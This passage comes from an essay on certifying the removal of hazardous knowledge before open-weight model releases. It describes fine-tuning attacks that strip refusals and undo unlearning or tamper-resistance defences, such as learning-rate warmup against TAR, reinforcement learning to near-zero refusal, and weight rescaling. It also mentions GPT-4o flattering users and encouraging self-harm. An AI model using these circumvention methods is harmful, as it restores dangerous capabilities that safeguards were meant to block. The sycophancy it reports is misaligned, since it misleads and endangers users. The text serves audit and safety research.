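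The published version may not be the one that customers used. The Grok-1 weights came from the end of pretraining, before xAI tuned the model for conversation. If a provider applies unlearning during that later tuning and then publishes the earlier version, an audit of the chatbot does not apply to the weights that people download.

A release announced as "open source" may not include the model's weights. In July 2026 xAI published the code of Grok Build, a programming assistant that uses its Grok 4.5 model. According to Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026), the release contains the assistant's core loop, coding tools, user interface and extension system. None of these is the model itself, so the release gave nobody a new way to train Grok 4.5, and a certificate about that model could have stayed in force.

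Publishing a model's weights is different because nobody can undo it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published in August 2025, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

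### A certificate that lapses

A certificate based on an API-only audit should therefore name the access it assumes and lapse when that access changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this for audit findings in general. Letting the certificate lapse works well enough when a provider opens a fine-tuning service, because the provider can close the service again. When a provider publishes the weights, a lapse alone protects nobody, because other people already have copies by then. The provider therefore also has to promise not to publish until the exact file it intends to release has passed a weight-level audit.

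Providers should run that audit long before the release date. Fixing a problem might take months of retraining, so a provider that finds hidden knowledge in the last week has to choose between breaking a public promise and releasing the model anyway. The certificate should also depend on actual publication rather than the announced date, since releases slip and sometimes come early.

Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could offer a fine-tuning service as a step towards publishing a model's weights. The developer would usually leave the training data unrestricted to see what people might do with the weights, so malicious customers would have little reason to disguise their data. This would give the developer evidence of misuse while it could still withdraw the model. But an attacker who knows that the weights are coming can wait for them, so a trial that found no misuse would not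 be very reassuring.

### What the audit has to state

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should write down which attacker they have in mind before they test a model, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The description would cover technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Once the weights are public, the attacker could be anyone, so the provider can't discover the right description and has to choose and state how strong an attacker the certificate covers.

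*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* offers a precise form for the pass mark. The tester fixes a class of attacks and three limits, and the model passes if both of these hold:

- no attack in the class raises the score on the forbidden material above ε_f while keeping general ability above ε_u;
- at release, the model's general ability is no more than ε_r below the original's.

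The limit ε_u excludes attacks that badly damage the model, and ε_r prevents the developer from passing the audit by badly damaging the model before the attack. A relearning audit should apply ε_f to excess recovery instead of the raw score.

Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the class of attacks. The experiments already described, and those below, suggest at least the following:

| What to vary | Minimum to try |
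|---|---|
| Training text | Forget set, harmless text on related subjects, unrelated text, and one part of a set of independent facts |
| Learning rate | Several, with and without a gradual start |
| Length | From one step to thousands, with scores saved along the way |
| Random order of the text | Several for each setting |
| What the attack trains | All the weights, and a small adapter |
| Changes other than training | Rounding or deleting weights, disturbing internal activity, rescaling |
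| Questions | Multiple choice, chat format and written answers |

The certificate should give the total budget in examples, steps, computing time and money. Casper and colleagues also list other methods, including merging the model with another one, and note that no existing test suite covers the full range.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, a strong training system and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

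They used reinforcement learning. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to 0% and left its abilities intact. For biology, they also trained it to search the web, answer questions from several expert datasets (including WMDP), and find errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges.

The biology version beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored below it on the rest. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On outside tests by SecureBio, the two models scored about the same. The hacking training achieved very little, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b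 Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even this fine-tuning did not bring the model to the High level.

OpenAI's test measured the model's total ability, not whether particular knowledge was gone, so it was not a relearning audit. It is still a good example of a test with a named attacker and a serious budget. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

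Wallace and colleagues' tests have two gaps that would matter for a removal certificate. They tested a near-final version of the model, not the released file. They also say an attacker might gain more by training the model further on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, which is roughly what a relearning audit would do with the forget set.

### Leaving the material out of training

OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets in the model's training text. This made no visible difference to gpt-oss's performance on biology, which was about the same as that of o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the same cut. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that removing the material much more thoroughly can work far better.

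They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. A program first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on hazardous biology, which left more than 90% of documents unflagged. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier then read the flagged documents and chose which to discard, which took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything flagged, about 8% of the main training text. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on subjects outside biology.

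O'Brien and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual test, WMDP's biology questions. Always picking the longest option scores 46%, so a score well above the 25% expected from random guessing need not indicate any knowledge of biology. They therefore dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

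For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on two passes through 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack better than unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, the rerouting method that Che and colleagues tested. O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold improvement over existing safeguards. Training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

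A model trained on filtered data is nearly the never-taught model that a relearning audit needs for comparison. Most of what it gains from 305 million tokens is new learning, so the 10,000 steps measure how long the subject takes to teach rather than how well it was hidden. Filtering has to happen before training, so a provider that expects to publish a model eventually should decide by then what to leave out. Once the model is a commercial service, unlearning is the only cheap option left.

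The filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt, and they answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but fine-tuning removed that protection too. The researchers point out that the weakness can be useful in a closed model, because a provider could give trusted customers a database of sensitive biology and withhold it from everyone else. The provider loses that control when it publishes the weights.

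O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much, and the attacks used only one learning rate. They took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. OpenAI's imagined attacker had about 10,000 times as much to spend. Part of the difference is due to model size, since gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many weights, but most of it reflects greater effort.

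They think good training data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That is plausible for a model that really lacks the knowledge. The difficulty of getting good data gives little protection to a model that only hides the knowledge, because harmless text can often bring it back.

### Defences that failed when someone else tested them

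TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, resisted tampering best in Che and colleagues' comparison. Its developers had tested it against 28 attacks and reported that it could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of those attacks on the published TAR model, using the developers' own code and running each attack five times with different random seeds. The developers had reported that two of the attacks restored no accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and that the third raised it to about 45%. In the most successful run of each attack, Qi and colleagues raised accuracy from about 25% to more than 60%, close to its level before unlearning.

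They also worked out why TAR had seemed so strong. The first few training steps made such large changes that they damaged the model, so the attack often failed. An attacker can avoid this by raising the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps, instead of 30, and then slowly lowering it. With that change, the attack worked far more reliably, and even training on harmless biology text from the retain set largely restored the score.

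An earlier TAR model failed without any further training. Its accuracy rose above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in an ordinary chat format and read the whole answer. The developers' corrected version no longer had this weakness, but it often answered simple biology questions with nonsense and scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

Repeating each attack is therefore essential. If one random order in five breaks a defence, an auditor who runs the attack once has an 80% chance of missing the weakness. Running it five times, with a new random order each time, lowers that chance to about a third.

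Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims about durable safeguards, but don't conclude that such safeguards are impossible. They give the example of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to know even though it doesn't mean that nobody can open the safe. A removal certificate could likewise guarantee at most 5 points of excess recovery against a listed set of attacks, up to 10,000 steps and $10,000 of computing.

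Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically in *TamperBench*. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, for a total of more than 7,500 runs. They counted the most harmful result that lowered general ability by no more than 10%. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, each model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five models with special defences against tampering.

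These scores measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so they do not apply directly to removed knowledge. Training a model to stop refusing exposes knowledge it already has without adding what it never learned. The same search procedure can be used for removed knowledge, but the auditor has to allow for the best of many attempts scoring above chance by luck. A model that only guesses will average 25% on 157 four-option questions, but the best of 40 independent attempts will typically score about 32%. The auditor should give the never-taught model the same 40 attempts, or choose the settings on one group of questions and report the score on another.

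### No information left, and one step to recover

Even perfect removal does not guarantee that an attack will take long. Rosati and colleagues proved this in October 2026 with a model that has a single weight, *a*. The input X is either −1 or +1, the correct answer is X, and the model's answer is *a* × X.

Suppose the developer releases the model with *a* = 0. It now answers 0 to everything, so its output reveals nothing about the correct answer, and the weight holds no trace of any hazardous example. The attacker then trains it on one example, such as X = 1 with the answer 1. The error is

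½(*a* − 1)²,

which has a slope of −1 at *a* = 0. One training step of size 1 therefore moves *a* from 0 to 1, and the model gets every question right.

The model had no information about the answers, but its structure put it one step away from the right rule. A never-taught model with the same structure would also start at 0 and learn the rule just as fast, so the excess recovery is zero. The example is therefore compatible with a certificate of removal, but it refutes a further promise that a provider might be tempted to add, that a model lacking particular knowledge will be slow to acquire it.

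It also depends on one rule covering every question. No such rule connects independent facts such as birthdays, so training on some of them can't reveal others that have left no trace in the weights. Deeb and Roger's test is still sound for such facts.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning* gives a less artificial example. Its experiments applied unlearning methods to a small Qwen model that had never seen certain facts about 20 invented authors, then trained the model on some of them. After RMU, the model scored only 0.032 out of 1 for reproducing those facts, but brief training raised the score to 0.257, so the low score at release did not mean the facts were impossible to teach.

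Rosati and colleagues then applied their rescaling trick, which alters how fast a model learns but none of its answers, to the published *Deep Ignorance* models. They trained the models for 293 steps on WMDP biology questions and averaged three runs:

| Model | Accuracy on the attack's training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
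| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% |

They conclude that the filtered models' resistance is just an artefact of how the weights are scaled. That seems too strong, because the rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind on the held-out questions, although with three runs the difference is uncertain. They also sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one they compared it with. An attack of 293 steps on test questions is also very different from one of 10,000 steps on scientific papers.

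But rescaling did shrink the gap from nearly 15 points to 6, and an attacker can do it in moments without any data. Auditors who report how many steps a model resists should therefore look for the rescaling that makes the model learn fastest, and do the same for the comparison model.

### What the release adds

A provider could object that this effort is unnecessary if other open models already supply the same knowledge by the release date. Zhang cites estimates that open-weight models lag six months to a year behind the best closed ones. If a developer publishes a model's weights a year after launch, as xAI did with Grok 2, the release may give attackers little they couldn't already download. On this view, the audit should measure how much knowledge the release adds.

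OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss. According to the model card, OpenAI assessed whether an attacker could bring the model to the High level and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing models, so their comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

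The objection is a strong one when the question is whether to publish. It does not make a false certificate true, as these invented scores after the same attack show:

| Model | Score after the attack |
|---|---|
| The model awaiting release | 62% |
| The best open model already available | 60% |
| A never-taught version of the model awaiting release | 31% |

The excess recovery is 31 points, so the provider can't honestly claim to have removed the knowledge. But the release would add only 2 points to what attackers can already get. The provider might reasonably publish the model without the certificate.

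The comparison is useful only for knowledge that other models also have. Many models have learned virology from public papers, but perhaps only one has learned a particular patient's records or a company's internal documents. In that case, nothing already available can serve as a comparison, and everything an attacker recovers is new.

Even for hazardous biology, the result depends on the baseline. Zhang notes that developers often struggle to agree on one, and a provider could choose an easy test or a rival model that makes its own look good. The auditor should choose the rivals shortly before the release, attack them as hard as it attacks the new model, and count only those whose weights people can download.

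Small additions can also add up to a large one. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores 2 points higher than the best one available, each can truthfully call its own contribution minor, but the score attackers can reach rises by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider the total risk as well as the increase. An audit before publication should therefore report excess recovery for the certificate. For the decision to publish, it should report the gain over existing open models and compare the model's score with a fixed ceiling that doesn't change when a rival releases a more dangerous model.
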